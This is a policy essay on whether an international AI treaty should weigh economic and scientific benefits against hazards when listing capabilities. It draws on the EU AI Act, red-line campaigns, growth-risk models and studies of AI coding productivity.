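A test helps a committee decide which capabilities to list only if it separates some from others. If nearly every general-purpose capability is very valuable, a test of economic value will give nearly the same result for each one.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the premise in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They list abilities that they expect to be very useful to society but also to create or worsen catastrophic risks. These include summarising information, writing code, finding software flaws, manipulating people into giving away access or secrets, and carrying out complex plans.

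The obvious objection is that a benefit test measures how valuable a capability is, rather than whether it has any value, and one capability can be worth a hundred times as much as another. Some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new nerve agents, also have very little civilian value, and a benefit test would easily identify them.

A benefit test would list nerve-agent design, but so would a hazard-only rule. The benefit test is therefore worth adding only if it improves decisions about capabilities that are both dangerous and useful. For those, the committee would need estimates accurate enough to rank one broad skill against another. If economists could value flaw-finding to within about a factor of two, this argument for ignoring benefits would be much weaker. But if their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, committee members could pick whichever figure suited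 them.

### Irreversible harm and AI red lines

Another argument is about fairness:

1. Some harms are so large and permanent that nobody can repair them or compensate for them.
2. Many of the people who would suffer these harms receive little of the gain from the capability.
3. Adding up gains and losses lets one group's profit cancel another group's loss, which is unfair if the losers neither agreed to the risk nor can receive compensation.
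4. So profit should not count against listing a capability that could cause such harms.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells banks in rich countries an AI that finds software flaws. A criminal gang gets a copy and uses it to shut down the only large hospital in a small country, and patients die. The banks may have saved billions, but the patients received none of that money.

Campaigners for AI red lines reason in a similar way. The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, helped to launch a Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* justifies red lines on the ground that some AI applications, capabilities and behaviours threaten society with large-scale, irreversible harm, regardless of how useful they are. Jackson and colleagues trace this reasoning to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints,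 meaning things that nobody may do whatever the gain. They cite the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks as intolerable instead of managing them.

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss where to draw such lines. One proposal, based on hazard alone, would bar a system from public release if it could change people's beliefs on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of its users. The proposals attracted notable support, according to The Future Society, but not full consensus.

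The older treaties are an imperfect precedent. Hardly anyone needs a landmine for peaceful purposes, and the chemical weapons treaty allows peaceful uses of chemicals such as phosgene. The London participants' unacceptable cyber risks included AI systems for the "automated discovery and exploitation" of a wide range of vulnerabilities. Taken literally, that wording also covers the tool a phone maker uses to test and repair its own software.

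Participants also raised benefits in the discussion. Some wanted strict bans on AI for children, while others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's rights to expression and association. They also disagreed about the value of individual AI tutoring. Other participants doubted that anyone could set a non-arbitrary limit on AI systems that improve AI systems, because developers already use AI this way and the progress is continuous.

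A more basic objection to the fairness argument is that restricting a capability can also permanently harm people who had no say. If a ban stops a software maker from finding a flaw and attackers find it by other means, the hospital's patients still die.

Supporters can answer that wrongly listing a capability is easier to correct than wrongly leaving it off. Members can relax a listing at their next meeting, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a good reason for caution before a release. But relaxing a listing later doesn't help someone who has died in the meantime, so the argument works best for harms that would far exceed anything lost through delay. To identify those harms, the drafters have to compare them at least roughly with the benefits.

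### If a listing only triggers scrutiny

The last, practical argument is that members lose little by ignoring economic benefits at the listing stage if a listing triggers only scrutiny. They can consider those benefits when they decide on stricter measures. They would then be weighing a particular control measure, instead of guessing what a listing might lead to.

The case for listing on hazard alone depends on a listing having light consequences, as it formally does under the Rotterdam Convention, which leaves each import decision to the importing country. Yet Chasek (2023), in *The Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure*, reports that many members treat a listing as a ban, while others accept that it is not a ban but expect one to follow. Some producer countries and companies therefore lobby against listings, and in April 2023 members had still not agreed to list six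 chemicals that had been on the agenda for years.

One of them was acetochlor, a pesticide. At the 2022 conference, opponents argued that farmers in their countries used it and that a listing would raise the cost of growing food. They also warned of harm to the global trade in cheap food. Supporters replied that acetochlor damages people's health. The two sides also disagreed about what a listing does. Opponents said it was tantamount to a ban, while supporters said it only helps countries exchange information.

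Chasek's account is good evidence of what governments fear, but it doesn't show how much producers lose after a listing, and governments may express some of that fear only as a bargaining tactic. Still, the fear has some basis. If an AI treaty listed flaw-finding, the software's maker could lose money even if the treaty required only a notification. An insurer might refuse to cover a hospital that used a listed system, or a cautious company might cancel its contract.

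Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring a separate vote for any heavier duty and by stating in the schedule that a listing is not a ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention is somewhat encouraging, because industry still makes phosgene, which has been on the convention's schedules from the start. But the Rotterdam procedure doesn't prohibit imports either, and members still misread it as a ban. Clear drafting would probably reassure some governments, but not those that expect the duties to grow.

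### The EU AI Act as a working case

The EU's AI Act resembles hazard-only listing, although it classifies whole models instead of separate capabilities. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This means a risk, specific to the most powerful capabilities, that could significantly affect the EU market through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

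Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above a tenth of that level.

When the European Commission itself decides whether to class a model as a systemic risk, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. These include the model's capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. Wide use by businesses therefore helps to bring a model into the class. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, imposes lighter duties for chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The EU's approach makes more sense for AI, because a fault or misuse can spread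 to everyone who relies on the same model.

A provider, the company that puts a model on the market, can contest the classification. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, it must show that the model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof on the provider and reject safeguards, existing or planned, as a reason for exclusion. A company that trained its model to refuse attackers' requests could count this towards its duty to reduce risk, but not as a reason to remove the model from the class. The guidelines don't offer economic value as a ground either. The class therefore depends mostly on hazard, despite the word "risk" in its name.

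The duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition, and contesting the classification does not suspend them. If the Commission designated a model on its own judgement, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

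Providers can still sell a model after it is classified as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does recognise one kind of benefit. It exempts providers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, partly because such models support research and innovation, but the exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk class.

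The Act shows that officials can classify models without calculating what each one is worth. It is weaker evidence that a treaty could do the same, because the Commission can designate a model without asking a conference of states, and lawmakers had already weighed innovation against safety when they wrote the Act's duties. Nobody knows whether providers or governments would tolerate the same procedure if it led to a ban.

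### A schedule with almost everything on it

The strongest objection to listing on hazard alone is that the schedule might include almost every general capability and so provide no targeted protection. Writing fluent text helps a fraudster, writing code helps a malware author, and planning helps anyone organising an attack. An ordinary chatbot can do all three to some degree, so a treaty that listed each ability because of the harm it can cause would cover nearly every modern AI system.

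Listing too many systems would weaken oversight of the dangerous ones as well as add paperwork. If a treaty had 50 inspectors, it could assign ten to each of five dangerous systems, but with 5,000 systems listed, each inspector would have a hundred to watch. Governments would also insist on duties light enough for a translation service, and the same duties would then apply to the flaw-finding system. The Stockholm Convention avoids this problem with its half-life threshold, but capabilities have no equivalent.

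In ordinary life, such lists may be short partly because they leave out useful things. Kitchen knives kill people, but few governments want to license them, partly because everyone has to cook. A supporter of hazard-only listing could reply that a knife seldom kills many people at once, so a minimum level of harm would exclude knives without considering their usefulness. Cars do far more damage, and governments in effect list them by requiring licences and number plates, even though cars are extremely useful.

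California's AI law, SB 53, sets a minimum of this sort. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But "contribute" is a broad term, since ordinary programming skill or a good translation of a technical manual could contribute to an attack on that scale. A minimum level of harm therefore shortens the schedule only if the committee also requires a close link between the capability and the harm.

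The EU keeps its class small by ranking models. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a level the European Commission expects to change as the technology advances. This stops the class from growing to include every chatbot. But a new model could fall outside the class even though its capabilities would have put it inside two years earlier and the hospital's old computers are still just as easy to break into. A treaty that used ranking would also need to list some fixed dangers.

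A committee could also narrow its schedule by assessing risk as well as hazard, without considering economic value. Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because the harm also depends on who attacks and how well the targets defend themselves. They want assessors to trace each step from a capability to the damage. For flaw-finding, a committee would ask which attackers could get the system, which computers they could break into and what would then stop working. It might list flaw-finding on those grounds and leave general programming off.

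This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it requires evidence that committees may not have. Jackson and colleagues report that benchmark tests can show that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Incident records often don't reveal whether AI played a part, and structured expert interviews take time and money. A committee that waited for all this evidence could leave flaw-finding off the schedule for years while attackers were already using it.

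## What is the case for weighing economic and scientific value?

Under a hazard-only rule, a committee considers only the people a capability could hurt, even though listing it could hurt people too. Supporters of weighing benefits think this leads to bad decisions, and that governments won't stay in a treaty if the committee ignores what they lose under it.

### Delay can cost lives

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, according to the philosopher Bostrom (2026) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is roughly 62 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that medicines designed with AI would prevent 1% of these deaths. If a treaty delayed the medicines by a year, about 620,000 more people would die. A committee could easily leave these deaths out of its assessment, because nobody could identify the patients who would have lived.

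The argument has a simple form:

1. A death from a late cure is as bad as a death from an attack.
2. Restricting a capability can delay cures.
3. A committee that counts only deaths from attacks may cause more deaths than it prevents.
4. So the committee should count both.

Some people reject the first premise because they think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. In their view, a government that approves a dangerous system exposes people to a new threat, while one that delays a medicine leaves them with a disease they already had. This is a reason to give lost cures less weight, but hardly anyone would give them no weight at all.

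Whether the second premise holds depends on the capability. Listing the ability to find software flaws would not delay medicines unless members could enforce the listing only by banning models that can also do biology research. Restrictions can also discourage research that they don't forbid. The economist Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. That is a large drop, but a patented invention may never lead to a cure, and some of the missing inventions may have been useless or unsafe.

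### When the same capability prevents attacks

A dangerous capability may also protect people from the danger it creates. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old, across every major operating system and browser. The company gave selected defenders access to the model first. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) says independent reviewers had checked about 198 of the flaws by hand.

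The same article covers an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool to carry out 80% to 90% of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and about four of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that an Anthropic model largely wrote that part of their article. Neither account shows whether the capability prevents more break-ins than it causes.

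If the capability prevents more attacks than it enables, a ban would make computers less safe. This is a good argument against looking at hazard alone, but only partly an argument for looking at economic value. A committee could estimate how many attacks the capability prevents and enables without putting a price on them. It would need prices only to compare the remaining danger with other kinds of benefit, such as higher productivity.

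### The basic calculation

When the harm is a catastrophe that may never happen, comparing the harm avoided with the benefit forgone requires a probability. Suppose that the catastrophe would cost L, and that its chance of happening in a given year is p if members don't list the capability. A listing reduces that chance by a share, r, and costs B in lost or delayed benefits. Members should list the capability when:

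p × r × L > B

Critics say a rule that ignores benefits can choose the worse outcome. In a hypothetical case, a listing would delay $50 billion of benefits over a year and halve the chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe. The listing breaks even if the chance of catastrophe without it is 0.5% a year, because halving that chance avoids $50 billion of expected harm. If the chance is 1%, the listing avoids $100 billion of expected harm and the members should adopt it. If the chance is 0.1%, it avoids only $10 billion and they shouldn't. A committee that considered only hazards would list the capability in both cases, and in the second the world would be $40 billion worse off on average.

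But nobody knows p to within a factor of ten. The catastrophe has never happened, so there is no record from which to estimate its frequency, and two careful experts could easily arrive at 0.1% and 1%. Averaging their estimates doesn't settle whether to list the capability, because the average depends on how likely the committee thinks each possible value is. If it thinks the two figures are equally likely, the average chance is 0.55%, and it should list by a narrow margin. If it thinks the true figure could lie anywhere between them, and is as likely to be between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 0.4% and 0.8%, the average is about 0.39%, and it shouldn't list.

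The listing's effect is also uncertain. If attackers could switch to models from states outside the treaty, the listing might reduce the chance of catastrophe by a tenth instead of a half, and the break-even chance would rise to 2.5%. If the listing slowed repairs enough to make a catastrophe more likely, r would be negative and no value of p could justify it.

The formula is more useful when the costs are very low or very high. Suppose notification costs $20 million a year and reduces the chance of the same catastrophe by one hundredth. It breaks even if that chance is 0.01%, which is well below both experts' estimates, so they can agree on it. A ban that halves the chance but costs $1 trillion breaks even at 10%, and both experts should reject it. Their disagreement matters for the measures in between, which governments would probably spend most of their time on.

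### How much risk could growth justify?

Several economists have built more elaborate versions of this calculation for AI as a whole. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in American history, but each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to use it. Another year is worthwhile as long as:

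δ × v ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at about 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the gain is 10% of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 6%, so using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, v rises, and using the AI stops being worthwhile when v reaches 10.

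How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists write as γ and which describes how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being whether they are rich or poor, and well-being has no upper limit. When γ is 2 or more, the benefit shrinks so fast that even infinite consumption would add only a limited amount of well-being.

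If the yearly chance of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total extinction risk of 4%. But if the yearly chance is 2%, the first year's expected loss is 12% and society should never start using the AI, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones describes both the 1% and the 2% as "completely made up".

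In his second model, society takes the whole risk when it introduces the AI. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
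| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The forum post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* puts people's γ at around 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives a tolerable risk of about 10% for growth alone, twice the figure for a γ of 2.

When γ is 2 or 3, extra wealth justifies little risk, but longer life justifies a great deal. Jones explains that gains in life expectancy are in the same units as the risk of extinction, so they don't lose value as people get richer. This suggests that a treaty's committee should report medical benefits separately from commercial ones. It would have far more reason to be lenient with a capability that helps design drugs than with one that helps sell advertising. But skill in biology could also help someone make a pathogen, so the capabilities with the best case for leniency may be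 among the most dangerous.

Jones's models treat AI as a single technology that society either uses or doesn't, whereas a treaty could restrict one capability without restricting the others. He also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk falls. His calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people would disagree, and their view could justify tolerating less risk.

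### Waiting to learn

Waiting is easier to defend if people will know more later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and then some industries won't be able to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

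The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. In the numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, half of the industries that adopt it can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

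A better technology should sometimes spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its power. Faster growth then also makes a disaster worse, while a short delay gives up relatively little, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. But if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption. A state arguing for leniency therefore has to show both that a capability is very productive and that the possible damage is small in comparison.

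Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. One remedy they propose is to bar it from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough. A temporary listing could work similarly, although it would restrict capabilities rather than industries.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that people learn about the danger of a technology at the same speed however widely they use it. Gans replies that the case for delay depends on this assumption. If regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, they will discover them sooner when it is more widely used, so faster adoption can be better, especially if it is easy to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn from early use, but leave the question to later research.

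Whether treaty members should allow a capability first and restrict it later probably depends on the capability. Members could let companies use AI to write code, count how often the code is faulty, and restrict the capability if necessary. Releasing a model that designs pathogens would not be a sensible way to learn about it, so controlled tests would be a better source of evidence.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

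Bostrom makes a much bolder case for counting benefits. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. With a chance x that it kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy when:

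(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. His later models let safety improve over time, give less weight to distant years and allow for people who value each extra year less than the one before. In these models the best delay is often a few years or less, although it is longer when the risk starts high and falls slowly. In many cases he favours developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers could learn most about its safety once they had the finished system to study. A treaty that followed this advice would need to provide the power to impose a short pause at the right moment and end it when test results were good.

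He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less cautious countries, an exemption for national security might shift the work to the military, or a temporary pause might become permanent. These are possibilities rather than findings, but a committee weighing a ban would have to consider them because they would lower r in the basic formula.

The main objection, which Haggstrom raises in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom's analysis covers only people alive today, although extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Haggstrom doubts that most people would accept any serious risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states this limit, and in an online discussion of the paper Bostrom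 added that he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct moral stance, only that it may be part of one.

Haggstrom's point about consent applies to treaties too. Governments can consent on behalf of their citizens, however imperfectly, while a company that releases a model asks nobody for consent. But a government still has to decide how to vote, and its citizens would presumably want to know what they stood to gain as well as what they might lose.

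### Losses without a limit

All these calculations need a finite figure for the worst loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman questioned whether such a figure exists. People have little experience of extreme outcomes, so they can't rule out losses far worse than any they have seen. If the chance of a loss shrinks more slowly than its severity grows, the expected loss is infinite. Members should then be willing to give up almost anything to reduce the danger, and no ordinary benefit could outweigh it.

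Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that this result depends on special assumptions. Extreme losses have to be fairly likely, and well-being has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman recognised that a ceiling on the loss makes the total finite, though the answer may then depend heavily on where the ceiling is. Jones sets such a ceiling by giving death a value of zero and counting extinction as the loss of everyone's remaining well-being.

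Treating losses as infinite would also be of little use to a treaty committee, because even a tiny chance of catastrophe would justify a listing, and the schedule would again include almost everything. If the same capability might help prevent a different catastrophe, listing it and leaving it unlisted would both carry an infinite expected loss, and the committee could not use the formula to choose between them. Weitzman's argument is more persuasive as a warning against using a typical bad year to estimate L. It also supports a cautious standard of proof for harms that nobody can bound.

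### Meta's framework

Meta has applied a looser kind of weighing to its own models. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier AI Framework, it said it would consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release them. The framework covered catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled such a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk, and would not release a model that gave significant help towards one but did not enable it outright. The 2025 text predates Meta's current models, and later versions may differ.

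In that version, the most serious danger led to a halt however valuable the model was, so benefits could count for more below that level. A treaty could combine the two approaches in the same way. But Meta didn't say how much benefit would justify a given risk, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had weighed them well. It was also judging products from which it expected to profit. A treaty committee would be more independent, though much of its information about benefits would come from companies like Meta.

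### What states stand to lose

A listing that benefits the world may not benefit every state whose cooperation it needs. In the invented case with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the listing avoids $100 billion of expected harm and costs $50 billion. Suppose that one state has most of the AI companies and bears $40 billion of the cost, but would suffer only a fifth of the harm. It would pay $40 billion to avoid $20 billion of expected harm, so it has a reason to stay out. A committee that compared only the world totals would recommend the listing and still lose the state whose cooperation it most needed. The argument from participation therefore supports looking at each state's losses, and perhaps compensating some states, rather than applying a single worldwide benefit test.

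Dodge and Hochberg think no such arrangement would work between rivals. They argue that AI is essential to economic and military power, and that states will undermine any agreement that prevents them from improving their position. In their view, China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny advanced chips to its adversaries.

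Dodge and Hochberg's evidence is selective. They discuss German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements, but not the chemical weapons treaty, whose members accept inspections of working factories. They also give no direct evidence for their prediction that China would cheat on an AI treaty. Still, they identify a kind of loss that the basic formula handles badly. If listing a capability takes away one state's military lead, its rivals gain, so the loss largely cancels out in a worldwide total, though the state that had the lead will still care about it. Adding a benefit test to the treaty wouldn't satisfy Dodge and Hochberg, because they object to any binding limit on American AI.

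Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is less pessimistic. He points out that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. If governments came to see AI that way, they would tolerate larger losses. But their views on AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views on most other policy issues, so they may refuse to join an agreement they can't leave. If the other members can't physically stop a state from developing AI, its main reason to comply is to protect its reputation, and it may break the agreement if it finds the limits too tight.

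Finke proposes fixing a period for the limits and setting up a new organisation to decide what would make it safe to relax them. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Members could therefore revisit the lost benefits later, without making the decision to impose limits depend on them. Finke expects AI companies to put substantial effort into meeting the conditions for relaxation, whether or not the danger has passed.

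## How well can the benefits of a single AI capability be measured?

A committee that weighs benefits needs a figure for B, the yearly benefit at stake in a listing. In a hypothetical case, a bank pays $1 million a year for an AI model, and its programmers report that they finish in four days what used to take five. A state that opposes listing the flaw-finding capability cites the bank as evidence. But the programmers also use the model for other tasks, such as writing emails and designing apps, so only part of the saving comes from finding flaws. The bank's existing security tools would have found some of those flaws anyway. The $1 million is the AI company's revenue, which could be far more or far less than what the bank and its customers gained.

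### Separating one capability from the rest

An experiment could in principle isolate the benefit of flaw-finding. Researchers would give half of a company's programming teams the full model and the other half a version that can't find flaws, then compare how many break-ins each half suffered. The limited version would be hard to build, because removing the skill would also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

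Capabilities can also be worth more together than apart. Suppose a model that writes code and finds flaws saves a company $100,000 a year, but would save only $30,000 if it lost either ability, because staff would have to do half the work by hand. Losing either one then costs the company $70,000 a year. A committee could use that figure if it was listing just one of the abilities. If it listed both and added the two figures, it would get $140,000, more than the whole model saves.

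Existing studies fall far short of this experiment. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions. Such a tool can tell AI's code from people's, but it can't isolate the effect of a single AI skill. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had access to a software company's internal records and still couldn't tell how much each new generation of models had contributed. The records didn't show which model a developer was using, and each release coincided with a steep rise in use across the company. When the researchers added a fictitious release to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

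### One company's pull requests

In June 2025 the company in that study set a public target when its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for checking before it becomes part of the product. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and calculated the main results from the 564 who had been active for at least three months. These developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

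Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give increases of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Still, a state could cite an increase of 14% or 109% from the same records, depending on which side it was arguing for.

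Those percentages measure the number of pull requests, not their value. The researchers checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. But the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review took over much of the work.

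The study's closest evidence on flaw-finding is that bug fixes rose to about 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. But most bugs aren't security flaws, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes corrected old mistakes or new ones in AI-written code. If many were new, a committee that counted every fix as a benefit would be including repairs to errors that AI had introduced.

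The company also gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so the researchers consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Earlier results vary widely. He and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which AI made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, and a field study in which it made experienced open-source developers 19% slower.

### From code to products and profits

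More code is a benefit only if it leads to something people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether it does for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may use it privately.

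The table shows average output after developers adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
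| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that if AI's output became 1% cheaper relative to that work, producers would use only about 0.25% more AI output per hour of human work.

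The researchers also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which would include most of a bank's security repairs.

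Survey responses from companies show a similar pattern. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that eight in ten respondents say AI has improved their own productivity, but only 37% say it has had any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Both figures are based on respondents' impressions, and the 37% figure doesn't measure the size of the effect. Profit also may not reflect a real benefit. If every bank saves money and competition forces them all to cut their fees, customers gain while profits stay the same.

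### From one capability to economic growth

A government might want to go further and estimate what a capability adds to national output. Demirer and colleagues cite a formula for the most that automation could add when tasks depend on one another. If a share s of all spending goes on a set of tasks, fully automating them multiplies output by at most:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose that 2% of spending goes on writing and repairing software. Even if AI did all of that work at no cost, output would rise by only about 2%, because people would still need the same food, houses and nurses. Spread over ten years, that rise would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. If software's share of spending were 20%, output could rise by at most 25%.

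The formula assumes that tasks are moderately hard to substitute for one another, and the limit would be higher if substitution were easier. The formula also leaves out discoveries that create new industries. Still, it gives a reason to distrust any estimate of one capability's value derived from a growth figure for AI as a whole. The 10% annual growth in Jones's model, for example, was an assumption about what AI might do for the entire economy. A state could not reasonably attribute a tenth of that growth to flaw-finding just because its experts had counted ten important capabilities.

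### What developers earn and what society gains

Companies already record revenue, but a committee that used it to measure an AI tool's benefits could overstate how much those benefits had grown. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on one AI coding tool, Claude Code, rose about twentyfold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while developers produced only about 1.7 times as many pull requests.

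Revenue can greatly understate or overstate a capability's benefit. In one hypothetical case, a hospital pays $1,000 for an AI security check, which finds a flaw that would have led to a $5 million shutdown. In another, a bank replaces a $300,000 security tool with an AI tool that costs the same and works equally well, so the AI company earns $300,000 but society gains nothing. No fixed multiple of revenue would measure the benefit correctly in both cases, and a developer fighting a listing would have a reason to choose the multiple that makes the benefit look largest.

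### The disputed enzyme discovery

Scientific benefits are even harder to measure, because most of their value will come in the future and other scientists may be close to the same result. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said the model had done so "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

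About 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual examples of one type of enzyme, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for such an enzyme. Anthropic said an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. Its scientists then studied the pattern in the laboratory.

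Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. His group had studied the system for four years and shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken the work. He suggested that the model might have learned from it in training, but thought it more likely that Anthropic's search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the company implied. Anthropic has said it didn't train the model on users' conversations, and there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's material, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*.

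For a treaty committee, who deserves credit matters less than when the world would have learned of the system without AI. Suppose the discovery has a 1% chance of leading to a treatment worth $1 billion a year. Each year that AI brings the discovery forward is then worth about $10 million on average. If the Copenhagen group was about to publish, AI's contribution is worth almost nothing, even if Claude worked entirely independently. If nobody else would have noticed the pattern for 20 years, it is worth about $200 million. Mestre also says he used Claude extensively in his own research, so a committee would have to ask how far his group would have got without it.

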